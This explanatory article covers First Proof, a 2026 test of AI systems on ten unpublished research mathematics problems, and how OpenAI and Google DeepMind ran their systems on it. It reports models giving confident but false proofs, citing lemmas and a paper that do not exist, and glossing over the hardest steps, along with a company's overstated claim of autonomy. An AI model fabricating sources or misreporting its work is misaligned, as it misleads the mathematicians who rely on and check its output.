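# First Proof: the February 2026 test of AI on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics

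## What First Proof was and how its problems were kept unseen

First Proof is a test of whether AI systems can prove new mathematical results without human help. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own unpublished research, along with encrypted copies of the solutions, and invited anyone to try solving the problems with an AI system. They released the solutions on 13 February. The ten problems form the first batch of a continuing project, which held stricter, refereed rounds in June and October.

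*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from baking, where the first proof is the whole dough's rise before the baker divides it into loaves. The organizers meant the first batch of problems as a trial, to develop their ideas before they built a formal benchmark. Mathematicians were already using AI to search the literature, check manuscripts and write code, but the organizers thought it was still unclear how far the systems could get on research-level questions with no expert involved.

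The group first met in early December 2025 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. Over a few weeks its members tried candidate problems on public AI models. They ran a last set of tests on 4 and 5 February, then encrypted the solutions and published the problems on the 5th. Howlett (2026) reported in Scientific American, in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, that the solutions would be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) shared its proof attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February, within hours of the human solutions. In March the organizers added the human solutions to their paper, with comments on what the models had produced in their tests.

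### Proofs, lemmas, models and harnesses

A proof is a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted facts to a new statement, written so that another mathematician can check it. A lemma is a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem and seldom publishes as a separate paper. First Proof asked for proofs in the form most published proofs take, which is ordinary prose mixed with formulas. These proofs skip steps that an expert can fill in, and how much to skip is a matter of judgement. The alternative is a formal proof, written in a programming language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

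A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by generating text piece by piece. Many models can also search the web and run code. A harness is software that calls a model many times, for example to draft a proof, then to look for errors, and then to repair them.

Such a system can write something that reads like a proof even when the argument fails. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated collection of research-level proof problems, found that models almost never decline to answer. Their errors were usually few and well hidden. Typically, a single sentence confidently cited a "well-known result" for the key step, and it takes someone who knows the field to spot the error.

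### What the organizers objected to

At the start of 2026, the organizers had limited trust in the two main kinds of evidence about AI and mathematics. One kind came from contests. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Abouzaid and colleagues called contest questions an artificial domain that does not reflect what researchers do.

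The other came from the companies themselves. Daniel Spielman of Yale University, one of the organizers, complained to Howlett that people at the companies producing the models wrote almost all the papers about using them. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said. Another worry was that models are good at finding forgotten proofs in old papers and presenting them as original. One recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math had turned out to be a misrepresented literature search. An outsider reading such an announcement cannot easily tell whether the system solved the problem or looked up the answer.

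The organizers addressed this problem by using questions that had answers nobody could look up. They took no funding for the project and did no work for AI companies while it ran, though they accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI for the later batches. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had no part in the project, told Howlett that it seemed much better than any other experiment he had seen.

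### How they chose the ten problems

Each problem had to have come up naturally in an organizer's research, and the organizer, sometimes with collaborators, had to have solved it already. The proof had to be roughly five pages or less, and it could not have appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum.

The page limit shaped the batch more than any other rule. Abouzaid and colleagues set it because of the technical limits of the AI systems then on sale, and as a result many of the questions are too small to publish alone. Most are lemmas from longer works whose main theorems the organizers judged too hard for the systems. Finding each lemma in a long argument and restating it so that it made sense by itself took real effort. The limit later rose to eight pages, and then to twelve for the batch that *From Solvers to Research* (2026) dates to 14 October.

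The organizers tried about 20 candidates on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 Pro, and on GPT-5.2 Pro once it came out. They then applied four criteria:

1. The AI system had not turned up an earlier answer that the authors did not know about.
2. A one-page statement was enough for the systems to restate the question in their own language before starting on it.
3. The question's authors agreed to release a human proof of the right length by the deadline.
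4. No organizer contributed more than one problem.

The organizers did not require that AI models fail a problem for it to be included. They tested more candidates than they needed in order to find the boundary between what models could and could not solve. They also described their questions as drawn from "the true distribution" of what mathematicians work on. That claim is too strong, because ten people picked problems that fit on one page and have five-page proofs, and plenty of research has neither property.

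Eight of the ten problems ask whether something is true or possible, and the paper did not indicate the answers. Guessing would get about half of those right, so a "yes" or "no" was worth nothing without a proof. Problem 5 asked for a definition and a theorem, and Problem 10 for an algorithm with an analysis of its computational complexity. The table lists all ten problems with their authors. The eleventh organizer, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, did not contribute a problem.

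| Problem | Author | Field | The question in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Martin Hairer, EPFL and Imperial College London | Stochastic analysis | Take the random fields of a standard model from quantum field theory in three dimensions and add a fixed smooth function to each: do the same events still have probability zero? |
| 2 | Paul Nelson, Aarhus University | Representation theory | Can one fixed function, attached to a representation of a group of matrices, make a certain integral finite and nonzero for every representation of the next smaller group, given a suitable partner function each time? |
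| 3 | Lauren Williams, Harvard University | Algebraic combinatorics | Is there a natural random process on the rearrangements of a list of numbers whose long-run probabilities match a formula built from two known families of polynomials? |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava, University of California, Berkeley | Polynomials and finite free probability | If two polynomials have only real roots and one combines them by a special kind of addition, is a certain measure of how spread out the roots are at least as large for the result as for the two originals added together? |
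| 5 | Andrew Blumberg, Columbia University | Algebraic topology | How should one define a particular way of cutting objects with symmetry into layers, and how can one read an object's place in the layers from the parts that the symmetries leave fixed? |
| 6 | Daniel Spielman, Yale University | Spectral graph theory | Does every network contain a fairly large set of points whose links to each other carry only a small share of the network's total connectivity? |
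| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger, University of Chicago | Lattices in Lie groups | Can a certain kind of discrete symmetry group that contains an element of order two be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has, over the rational numbers, the homology of a point? |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid, Stanford University | Symplectic geometry | If flat "Lagrangian" pieces form a surface in four-dimensional space and exactly four of them meet at every corner, can one always smooth the surface and keep it Lagrangian? |
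| 9 | Joe Kileel, University of Texas at Austin | Tensor analysis | Is there a test made of polynomial equations, with degrees that stay fixed as the data grow, for whether the scale factors on a family of four-way arrays split into products of four separate factors? |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda, MathSci.ai | Numerical linear algebra | How can an iterative method efficiently solve one step of fitting a model to a large array with missing entries, without ever doing work in proportion to the full array? |

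Participants could let their systems use the internet and any other outside resource. Mathematicians consult published work, so a test with web access comes closer to real use. This access also meant that distinguishing problem-solving from search depended entirely on the assumption that the answers could not be found.

### What the encryption did and did not guarantee

Encryption turns a file into data that nobody can read without a key. The organizers published their solutions as an encrypted file and opened it eight days later. As long as the key stayed secret, participants could not copy the human solutions during the week. Anyone who had saved the encrypted file could also open it later and check that the organizers had not rewritten a solution after seeing what the machines produced. The organizers have since confirmed that the solutions in their March paper are identical to those they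 encrypted on 5 February.

Encryption protects only the encrypted copy of a solution. It does not show that the solution is correct, or hide a copy, sketch or closely related solution that already exists elsewhere. Sutherland told Howlett that the problems could not be found in any model's training data, and for most of them no one has shown otherwise. But a short sketch of the proof for Problem 1 had been on Hairer's homepage for some time, and earlier papers contained much of what was needed to solve Problems 9 and 10. Encryption also does not stop a human expert from solving a problem during the week and passing the idea to an AI.

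The organizers, Abouzaid and colleagues, disclosed another gap in the secrecy. To test the problems, they had to type them into the systems of Google and OpenAI, the companies whose models people most wanted to measure. The organizers switched off the setting that lets a company train on a user's chats, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. By the organizers' reading of the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a chat longer once it had removed the link to the user, and Google could keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers had looked at them.

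The organizers tried to keep their own answers private throughout, so the companies mainly held the questions and their own models' attempts at them. At worst, this gave the companies a head start on the problems, which matters less than a leaked solution would. Nothing in the published record suggests that either company used that head start, but the organizers could not rule it out, and they used a service that retains no data for the preliminary tests of the second batch.

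### What counted as a solution

According to the project's website, an AI model has answered a question if it can autonomously produce a proof that meets the standards of rigour and scholarship prevailing in the mathematical literature. The model must not rely on a human for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. Citations must give the exact number of the statement they rely on and refer to peer-reviewed articles or to preprints on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before publication.

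A proof fails the scholarship requirement if it relies on a theorem cited from a paper that does not contain it, even if the theorem is true. It also fails if it takes its central claim from someone's informal notes.

Autonomy is harder to define precisely. A person who supplies the key lemma has clearly broken the rule. It is less clear whether someone breaks it by running a model twenty times and picking the most convincing result, or by telling it to expand the third step without saying what is wrong there. Neither person has contributed a theorem, but both have used mathematical judgement. Williams later told Scientific American that once humans are involved, it becomes hard to say how much of a result is theirs. The organizers also had no way to enforce the definition, since they could ask participants to share complete transcripts but could not make them do so.

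### How the design compared with other tests

The organizers compared their project with three existing tests of research-level mathematics. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Schmitt and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University created IMProofBench. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) built software for *RealMath* that pulls theorems from newly posted papers and turns them into questions.

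| Test | Are the problems public? | Is the answer a proof? | Who grades it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, first batch | Yes, all ten | Yes | No formal grader; experts discussed the answers in the open |
| FrontierMath | Twelve of 338 | No, a value that a short program returns | A computer |
| IMProofBench | No | Yes, with short-answer questions on the side | The problem's author, from 0 to 3; a computer for the short answers |
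| RealMath | Yes | No, one exact number or formula | A computer |

First Proof was the only test that both made its problems public and asked for proofs, and both choices had drawbacks. A public problem can be used only once, because the next model can soon find its solution, and an expert has to read each proof.

Automatic grading takes far less work, but it reaches only a small part of mathematics. In one run, Zhang and colleagues extracted 14,747 theorems from papers and found that only 407, under 3 percent, had a single exact answer that a computer can check. They deliberately excluded results whose interest lies entirely in the proof. A correct answer is also weaker evidence than a correct argument. Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.51 between short-answer scores and human grades for the proofs on the 45 problems that had both. GPT-5.4, the best model they tested,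 scored 75 percent on the short answers to those problems and produced complete proofs for 49 percent of the problems in the main test.

With private problems, the difficulty is who gets to see them. Before a revision in June 2026, OpenAI had exclusive access to all 290 problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, with their solutions. The scores show no clear advantage from this access, though outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust. On problems whose solutions OpenAI had, GPT-5.4 Pro did better than on the rest in the lower tiers (52 percent against 42) but worse in Tier 4 (25 percent against 55).

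The field has changed since the organizers set up First Proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the June revision, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. By September, the best score on Tier 4, the hardest tier, had risen from about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The same model solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts and that this solution was close to his own. IMProofBench has grown to 77 problems and still accepts new ones. RealMath was meant to refresh itself indefinitely, but Schmitt and colleagues now describe it as unmaintained.

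Epoch AI has since tried a design that avoids both expert graders and leaked answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and accepted only proofs that a computer had checked in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of them, and four other systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom credit First Proof with using problems that are certain to have solutions and are of known difficulty. They also think its problems may be too few and too easy for current systems, and point out that experts must repeat the grading for every new system.

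### The weak points the organizers admitted

Abouzaid and colleagues did not call the first batch a benchmark, and the first reason they gave was its size. A typical mathematician might pose and settle only a few suitable questions a year. Even if the ten problems were a random sample from a larger pool, the score of a system that solved five would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A result of five against six, a 10-point difference, is therefore almost no evidence of which system is better.

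They also published no grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, or several different counterexamples, so a grader has to follow the whole argument in a submission and cannot just compare it with the official solution. In June, in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) called the first round an informal experiment in which they had enforced no rules and graded no solutions. Participants ran their own tests, nobody verified that the systems had worked alone, and people judged correctness through informal discussion on an online forum.

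Those gaps limit how well the first batch answered the complaints that had prompted it. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom summarize, the mathematician Terence Tao listed the usual flaws in announcements of AI proofs: people report successes but not failures, costs stay hidden, the amount of human help is unknown, and the solution may already have been in the literature. First Proof did most to address the risk that a solution already existed. Its fixed list of ten problems also made selective reporting easier to spot, because if a company published three proofs, readers could see that seven were missing. A team that failed at everything could still keep quiet, though, and the public knew only what each participant chose to disclose about cost and human help.

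Research includes choosing questions and inventing the concepts needed to ask them, but First Proof tested only the later step of proving a statement that somebody else had already made precise. The organizers stressed this limit more than any other, and no change of rules would remove it. Their example was the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it, but first William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new way of describing how they change. In June the organizers of the second batch wrote that they still had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI system could do such work.

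## The organizers' own tests of public models

The organizers tested commercial AI models on the ten problems before anyone else saw the problems. The models produced correct proofs for two problems, and the right theorem with a flawed proof for another.

The organizers tested public models in two stages. In the first, they spent several weeks trying about 20 candidate problems, which helped them choose the final problems and word them so that a model could follow them. In a New York Times interview, reprinted as The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), Tamara Kolda called her preliminary results on Problem 10 disappointing. The AI had ignored key information and contradicted itself, so she revised the statement and added more explicit instructions to give it a better chance. Mohammed Abouzaid said the group had also avoided questions involving pictures because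 AI systems are notoriously bad at visual reasoning.

In the second stage, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the organizers ran the final problems on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Kolda later wrote that the Google system was Gemini Deep Research, which is a different product, but both of the organizers' papers list Deep Think. The organizers tested no other company's models, though they added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 when they screened problems for the second batch.

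These were the best models on public sale at the time. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro had just solved 15 of the 48 problems in that benchmark's hardest tier, or 31 percent. The previous record was 19 percent, set by Gemini 3 Pro according to The Decoder, a technology news site. GPT-5.4 Pro soon scored 38 percent on the same tier, as Epoch AI reported, and by September GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the tier's revised version. The results below, from early February 2026, are therefore a poor guide to what models on public sale can do now.

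### The two prompts

The organizers used two prompts in the second stage. In both, they told the model that the question was research-level and had an answer. They asked for its best effort at a complete solution that met the standards of rigour and scholarship of the mathematical literature, written in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use.

The organizers used two prompts. In the first, they warned the model that the answer might not appear online but allowed it to search. In the second, which they labelled "Internet Discouraged", they told it to reason through the answer without using web search.

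Telling a model that a question has an answer gives it a small advantage over a researcher starting on a new question, who does not know whether anyone can settle it. Neither prompt included instructions on what to do if the model failed to find a proof.

The organizers' comments give little sign that searching helped. The second prompt, which told models not to search, produced the best answer to Problem 9 and the only attempt at the general case of Problem 4. On Problem 7, the same false statement appeared in answers to both prompts, as a theorem in one and a lemma in the other. There were too few runs to measure the effect of web access. Telling a model not to search also doesn't stop it from using papers in its training data, so a good answer to the second prompt could still owe a lot to the literature.

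### Two correct answers and a near miss

Each problem's author judged the answers to it and commented briefly on the best ones. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced confident proofs for every problem, but that only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

Joe Kileel called the best answer to Problem 9 essentially correct. It used the same equations as his solution but a different argument to show that they work. Kolda found the best answer to Problem 10 better than hers because it needed less computation. She adds in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both systems solved the problem.

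Of the remaining problems, the systems came closest to solving Problem 5. The best answers from both systems contained an essentially correct definition and theorem, but their proofs were sketchy or slightly garbled in places. Andrew Blumberg, the problem's author, said in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) that he would have considered such answers a good start from a graduate student. He also said the two problems the models solved completely were close to ones already solved in the literature.

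The score of two comes from the organizers' interviews and articles, since the comments contain no grades or total. A strict reading of the project's definition of a solution would reduce it to one, as the answer to Problem 10 used a known technique without citing its source. Kolda wrote that the answer fell short of the standard for citations but was otherwise good. Two is the fairer count because a journal referee would probably ask for the missing reference and accept the mathematics.

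### How the other answers failed

The failures on the remaining eight problems fall into four kinds.

| Kind of failure | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an easier or different problem | 2 | Some answers used a different function for each representation, when the problem asked for one that works for all of them. |
| | 3 | The best answer used a standard recipe that can produce any desired long-run probabilities, which the problem had ruled out as trivial. |
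| Relying on a source that does not prove the claim or does not exist | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro cited a rough sketch on Martin Hairer's homepage as if it were a detailed proof. |
| | 5 | Several answers cited lemmas that do not exist, and one attributed the result to an invented paper. |
| Leaving a gap at the hardest step | 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro asserted that a certain calculation would finish the proof but did not carry it out. |
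| | 6 | Gemini's answer began with correct statements and became very vague about how to finish. |
| | 8 | The best answers smoothed the surface near each corner but did not correctly join the pieces. |
| Using a false general statement | 7 | The proof depended on a rule about fixed points that fails when one simply slides a line along itself. |

The kinds of error overlap. The best answer to Problem 2 addressed the real question and found a suitable function, but relied on a supposedly standard result with a condition that never holds. On Problem 1, a model sometimes started from a false premise and reasoned correctly to the wrong conclusion.

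These errors also differed in how much they damaged the proof. Abouzaid thought that the answers to Problem 8 could be repaired with a lot of extra computation, but Nikhil Srivastava and Shmuel Weinberger concluded that the strategies used on Problems 4 and 7 could not succeed. Daniel Spielman thought it unlikely that Gemini's approach to Problem 6 could become a correct proof.

Hairer told the interviewer that the model tended to give a lot of detail on the easy parts and very little at the crux of the argument, a pattern seen in many of these cases. He compared this to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows where to start and where to finish but not how to get there, and who at some point will "just stick in 'and therefore' and pray".

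Better evidence for the pattern came in June, when expert referees graded answers from newer systems without knowing which system had produced each one. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees repeatedly complained that the systems worked through routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that do not contain the claimed result.

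Such proofs take a long time to check. On Problem 8, Abouzaid could tell early on that there had to be a gap, because the model had put the surface into a standard position near each corner and each edge without checking whether those choices were compatible. He still had to read one of the two answers carefully to find the exact error. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett 2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that models will overstate a result from the literature or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid added that some of the mistakes are ones no human who understood the terminology would make. A referee's usual sense of where to look for errors is therefore less useful.

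Some of the models' answers made clear that they did not solve the full problem. Several answers to the easier version of Problem 2 noted that the model had solved a weaker problem, though others did not. GPT-5.2 Pro's answer to Problem 6, which asks whether a certain positive constant exists, stated that the model could not answer the question and gave a correct partial result, that the constant can be at most 1/2 if it exists. This answer scores no better than Gemini's false proof if only solved problems count, but it is much more useful to a working mathematician because it is true and nobody has to spend time finding an error in it.

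### One attempt or the best of several

Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in the paper they posted on 5 February that they gave each system one attempt at each question. To keep the protocol clear, they did not discuss the answers with the systems "or even re-run the queries".

The organizers' later comments suggest that they ran the models more than once on at least some problems. Paul Nelson discusses the best attempt from several trial runs on Problem 2. Blumberg mentions "a number of LLM runs" on Problem 5, and Kileel contrasts the best answer to Problem 9 with others that were wrong. In *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe the answers as the best they could obtain.

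Both accounts may be accurate. Giving two prompts to each of two models produces four answers to a problem without repeating a query, and the earlier weeks of trials could have produced more. But the comments do not state how many answers each author had to choose from, and the score of two out of ten is the number of problems with at least one successful answer.

Solving a problem at least once in several attempts is easier than solving it in one. If a model has a one-in-four chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts is 1 − (3/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 68 percent, compared with 25 percent for a single attempt. The actual chances on these problems are unknown.

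Choosing the best answer also required an expert. Each author already knew the solution and could recognize a correct proof among the failures, an advantage an ordinary user would not have had. On Problem 9, some answers correctly gave the kind of test the problem asked for, while others claimed that no such test exists. Someone who asked once could easily have received a confident proof of the wrong answer. The success on Problem 10 looks more dependable because both systems managed it, although Kolda had by then reworded the problem to help them.

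However, picking the best of several answers makes the failures on eight problems stronger evidence of what the models could not do from a single prompt. If the organizers had asked only once, a failure could have been bad luck.

The score is also not an estimate of how many such lemmas a model could prove. The organizers reported no results for the ten or so candidates they left out, and their rule against problems with an earlier answer removed some of the cases where literature search works best.

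The tests also did not measure what a person could achieve by working with the models. The organizers expected further interaction to produce better answers. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe trying this on the same problems. When a model got stuck, they asked it to plan a strategy for several AI agents to explore different paths. When it presented a proof, often too early, they told it to audit the argument ruthlessly. They also had one model take apart and rewrite every step of a proof, and another model check the result. Models could often find errors in proofs of problems they could not solve.

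With these methods they produced proofs for Problems 3 and 10, which they said were still being audited. They consider it short-sighted to conclude that AI cannot do research mathematics because one prompt failed. They are right, but the gains from more elaborate methods were modest that week, at least for people using public models. Howlett reported in March that amateurs and professional mathematicians had built networks of models that checked one another's work, and that together they had solved only one problem beyond the organizers' two.

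## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran their systems

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both solved more of the ten problems than the organizers had with public models, but they worked very differently. OpenAI's researchers worked with an unreleased model for a week and published attempts at all ten problems. DeepMind's researchers pasted each problem into an automated system, let it run without intervening, and published answers to six. How much credit the AI deserves depends on the details of these procedures.

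### OpenAI's week with an unfinished model

OpenAI used a model that it was still training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a main aim of the training was rigour, so that the model could think for many hours and remain highly confident in its conclusions. The organizers published their problems on a Thursday, and James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, tried the model on them over the weekend. It solved Problems 9 and 10, the same two that public models had solved in the organizers' tests.

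OpenAI continued training the model during the week, and its researchers kept trying newer versions. By their estimate, the model solved at least three more problems. They count Problem 6, Problem 4 two days later, and Problem 5, for which OpenAI gives no date. The solutions to Problems 6 and 4 particularly pleased the team because many of its members knew those fields.

The proofs therefore came from several versions of a model rather than one fixed system. Lee wrote that it was incredible to watch a model "get tangibly smarter day by day". Some of that improvement must be due to training, but the researchers were learning too. By the end of the week they had seen many failed attempts and knew which strategies looked promising, and they passed some of this on to the later versions. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the training and the researchers' advice each contributed.

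OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February, one minute after the deadline, in a document of more than 60 pages. The attempt at Problem 3 takes about two pages and the one at Problem 8 about fourteen. OpenAI stated in the abstract that its models had generated and typeset all the attempts.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on social media that its solutions to six of the ten problems (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) "have a high chance of being correct". Howlett reported the same day that mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February OpenAI withdrew its claim on Problem 2, after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians convinced it that the proof was wrong. It maintained its claims on the other five and listed several of the remaining attempts as under review.

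### What OpenAI's researchers contributed

The organizers' definition ruled out human ideas and human help in isolating the core of a problem. OpenAI mentioned "expert feedback" when it released the proofs. On 20 February it described its role as "limited human supervision" and disclosed four kinds of human involvement.

When OpenAI's researchers prompted a new version of the model, they sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt. This is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the definition. Finding the right approach can be most of the work on a research problem, so pointing a model to it is help in isolating the core. The strategies seem to have come from the model's own earlier work, so perhaps no human invented them, but someone who understood the problem had to recognize which ones deserved another try.

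For some attempts, the researchers got feedback from experts and then asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof. OpenAI said this was to make the reasoning easier to verify. Whether it breaks the definition depends on what the researchers asked. Asking the model to write out a routine calculation gives it no help. But public models had tended to gloss over the hardest step, and asking a model to expand exactly that step shows it where its proof is weak.

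DeepMind's team considered the same case when planning how to take part. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that a proof could still count as autonomous after such an exchange, as long as its authors published the full transcript and observers agreed that the human had supplied no mathematical ideas. They add that on problems this difficult, only an expert can tell which points to ask about. Nobody can apply this test to OpenAI's proofs because, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the company's researchers did not keep clear records of their transcripts.

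The researchers also set up a back-and-forth between the unreleased model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. This is compatible with the definition, because no human contributes an idea when one AI model finds an error in another's proof. Many harnesses do the same thing automatically. But here people managed the exchange, and they could have added something of their own.

For some problems, OpenAI published the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. The definition does not mention selection, and Feng and colleagues read it as allowing the practice. But they also thought selection could give a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability.

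OpenAI described the kinds of help it gave the model but did not say which problems received each kind. It suggested strategies "sometimes", asked for expansion on "some attempts" and chose among several proofs for "some problems". A reader cannot tell whether the model produced its complete proof of Problem 6, for example, on the first try or after several rounds of advice. Problems 9 and 10 probably needed the least help, since the model solved them in the first weekend and public models could solve them too.

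### Did OpenAI break the rules?

The editor who introduced Kolda's essay called OpenAI's suggestions to the model "strictly against the rules of the project". Howlett also wrote that First Proof's rules "disallow human mathematical input or prodding".

This charge goes a little too far, since Abouzaid and colleagues enforced no rules in the first batch. They had defined what would count as a solution by an AI, but a company could still post work that its staff and its model had done together. Such work can be interesting, but it does not show what the model can do alone. In its account of 20 February, OpenAI does not claim that the proofs were autonomous. The abstract of its original document was less careful, because a model can generate every word of a proof while a person steers it.

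OpenAI also tried to show that the steering was unnecessary. On 20 February it added an appendix to its proofs, parts of which appear in the newsletter post *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*. The company wrote there that "we orchestrated the model work manually" for the original proofs, and then described an automatic procedure that would be the same for every problem. It has three prompt templates:

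1. The model receives the problem with an instruction to pursue a particular approach, which goes into a blank in the template.
2. The model checks a solution very carefully and lists any gaps that cannot easily be fixed.
3. The model hears that a referee has found issues with its solution, and has to address them.

OpenAI expected this procedure to give results "of roughly equivalent quality", but The Stack reported that the company had tried it on only one of the proofs. That trial took place after the deadline, when the human solutions were already online, so it is very weak evidence that the model could have produced all five proofs without help. OpenAI also called the procedure programmatic, which suggests that software fills in the blank for the approach. If a mathematician chose the approach instead, the result would not be autonomous, even if the rest of the procedure was automatic.

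OpenAI attributed its methods to haste. It called the week "a fast sprint" and admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like" for a properly controlled evaluation. Its purpose also differed from the organizers'. Lee had wanted a testbed for a model in training, and a developer can learn a lot by stepping in when a model gets stuck. The company argued that benchmarks can miss some of the hardest parts of research, such as sustaining a long chain of reasoning and handling ambiguity in a problem statement. It asked to discuss a more rigorous experiment with the organizers.

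### How Aletheia works

Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a mathematics agent named after the Greek word for truth. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, introduced it on 11 February, while the test was under way. Aletheia is a harness built on Gemini Deep Think, Google's model for long reasoning. It can also search the web and browse pages, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* explains that it uses this access to check theorems and avoid inventing sources. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the basic design as a closed loop of generating, verifying and correcting. On First Proof, the process had three stages:

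1. A researcher copied the problem from the organizers' file and pasted it in without changing or adding anything.
2. One part of Aletheia, the Generator, wrote a candidate proof, and another part, the Verifier, checked it. They could go through many rounds before a proof passed. Aletheia could also report that it had found no solution, or run out of time.
3. Any proof that passed went to Gemini 3 Deep Think with a fixed final prompt, which asked for one more check and a finished document.

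The final prompt instructed the model to act as an expert reviewer for a leading journal, analyse the problem independently, and then check the candidate proof line by line. The model had to return one of three verdicts. "Correct" meant that the proof needed no changes. "Wrong" meant that it had a fatal flaw, which the model had to explain without writing a new proof from scratch. "Fixable" meant that the approach was sound but the proof had minor errors or missing steps, and the model had to write out a complete corrected version.

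DeepMind settled on this prompt in advance and used the same words for every problem, so it could not contain a hint about any of them. The prompt also specified LaTeX for the answer, so nobody had to edit the text, even to format it. The researchers then judged the results and asked colleagues and outside experts for help. They did not reply to the model, even to ask about a point they did not understand. Feng and colleagues conclude that "there was absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions.

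DeepMind was this strict because the organizers' guidelines left room for doubt about what autonomy means. It never replied, so it didn't have to decide which replies autonomy would allow.

### Two versions and twelve answers

DeepMind ran two versions of its Aletheia agent with different base models. Aletheia A used the base model that Gemini 3 Deep Think used in February 2026, and Aletheia B used a Gemini base model from January. Both gave answers only to Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

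Feng and colleagues present the lack of an answer on some problems as a design choice. They regard reliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics. Experts have little time to check proofs, so the team suspects that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more often right. The lack of an answer is useful to readers, but it did not always mean the agent had judged that it had failed. Some runs reached the time limit. On Problem 3, Aletheia B produced a proof, but it was rejected as wrong at the final prompt.

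That was the only proof the final prompt rejected. The prompt marked Aletheia A's answers to Problems 5 and 7 as fixable and rewrote them, and it passed the other ten answers as correct, unchanged. Experts later rejected three of these twelve answers. They found a critical flaw in Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7, judged its answer to Problem 8 inadequate, and concluded that Aletheia B had misinterpreted Problem 5.

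It was also lenient about citations, although the prompt told the model to give an exact statement number for each one. Aletheia A's answer to Problem 2 cited two 1980s papers without those numbers, and DeepMind's team had to add them in a remark. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that many of the answers fail the organizers' citation requirement, but argue that the answers meet the standards mathematicians usually apply in print.

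The missed error in Problem 7 was hard for software to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later test of an AI agent that checks proofs, agrees with DeepMind that Aletheia A's proof is invalid and Aletheia B's is valid. The fatal error was well concealed, and GPT-5.4 struggled to say precisely why the step was wrong. To test whether their agent could find the real error, the researchers gave it help that Aletheia's own final check did not have. They cut the text down to the one flawed argument and stated an assumption that specialists in the area take for granted, because the agent might otherwise have objected to its absence.

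### How much the choice between two answers mattered

For each problem, DeepMind named one preferred solution, and only those solutions count toward its score. Feng and colleagues write that this choice "admittedly draws upon our own expertise". Human mathematical judgement entered DeepMind's result only through this choice, and its effect can be estimated.

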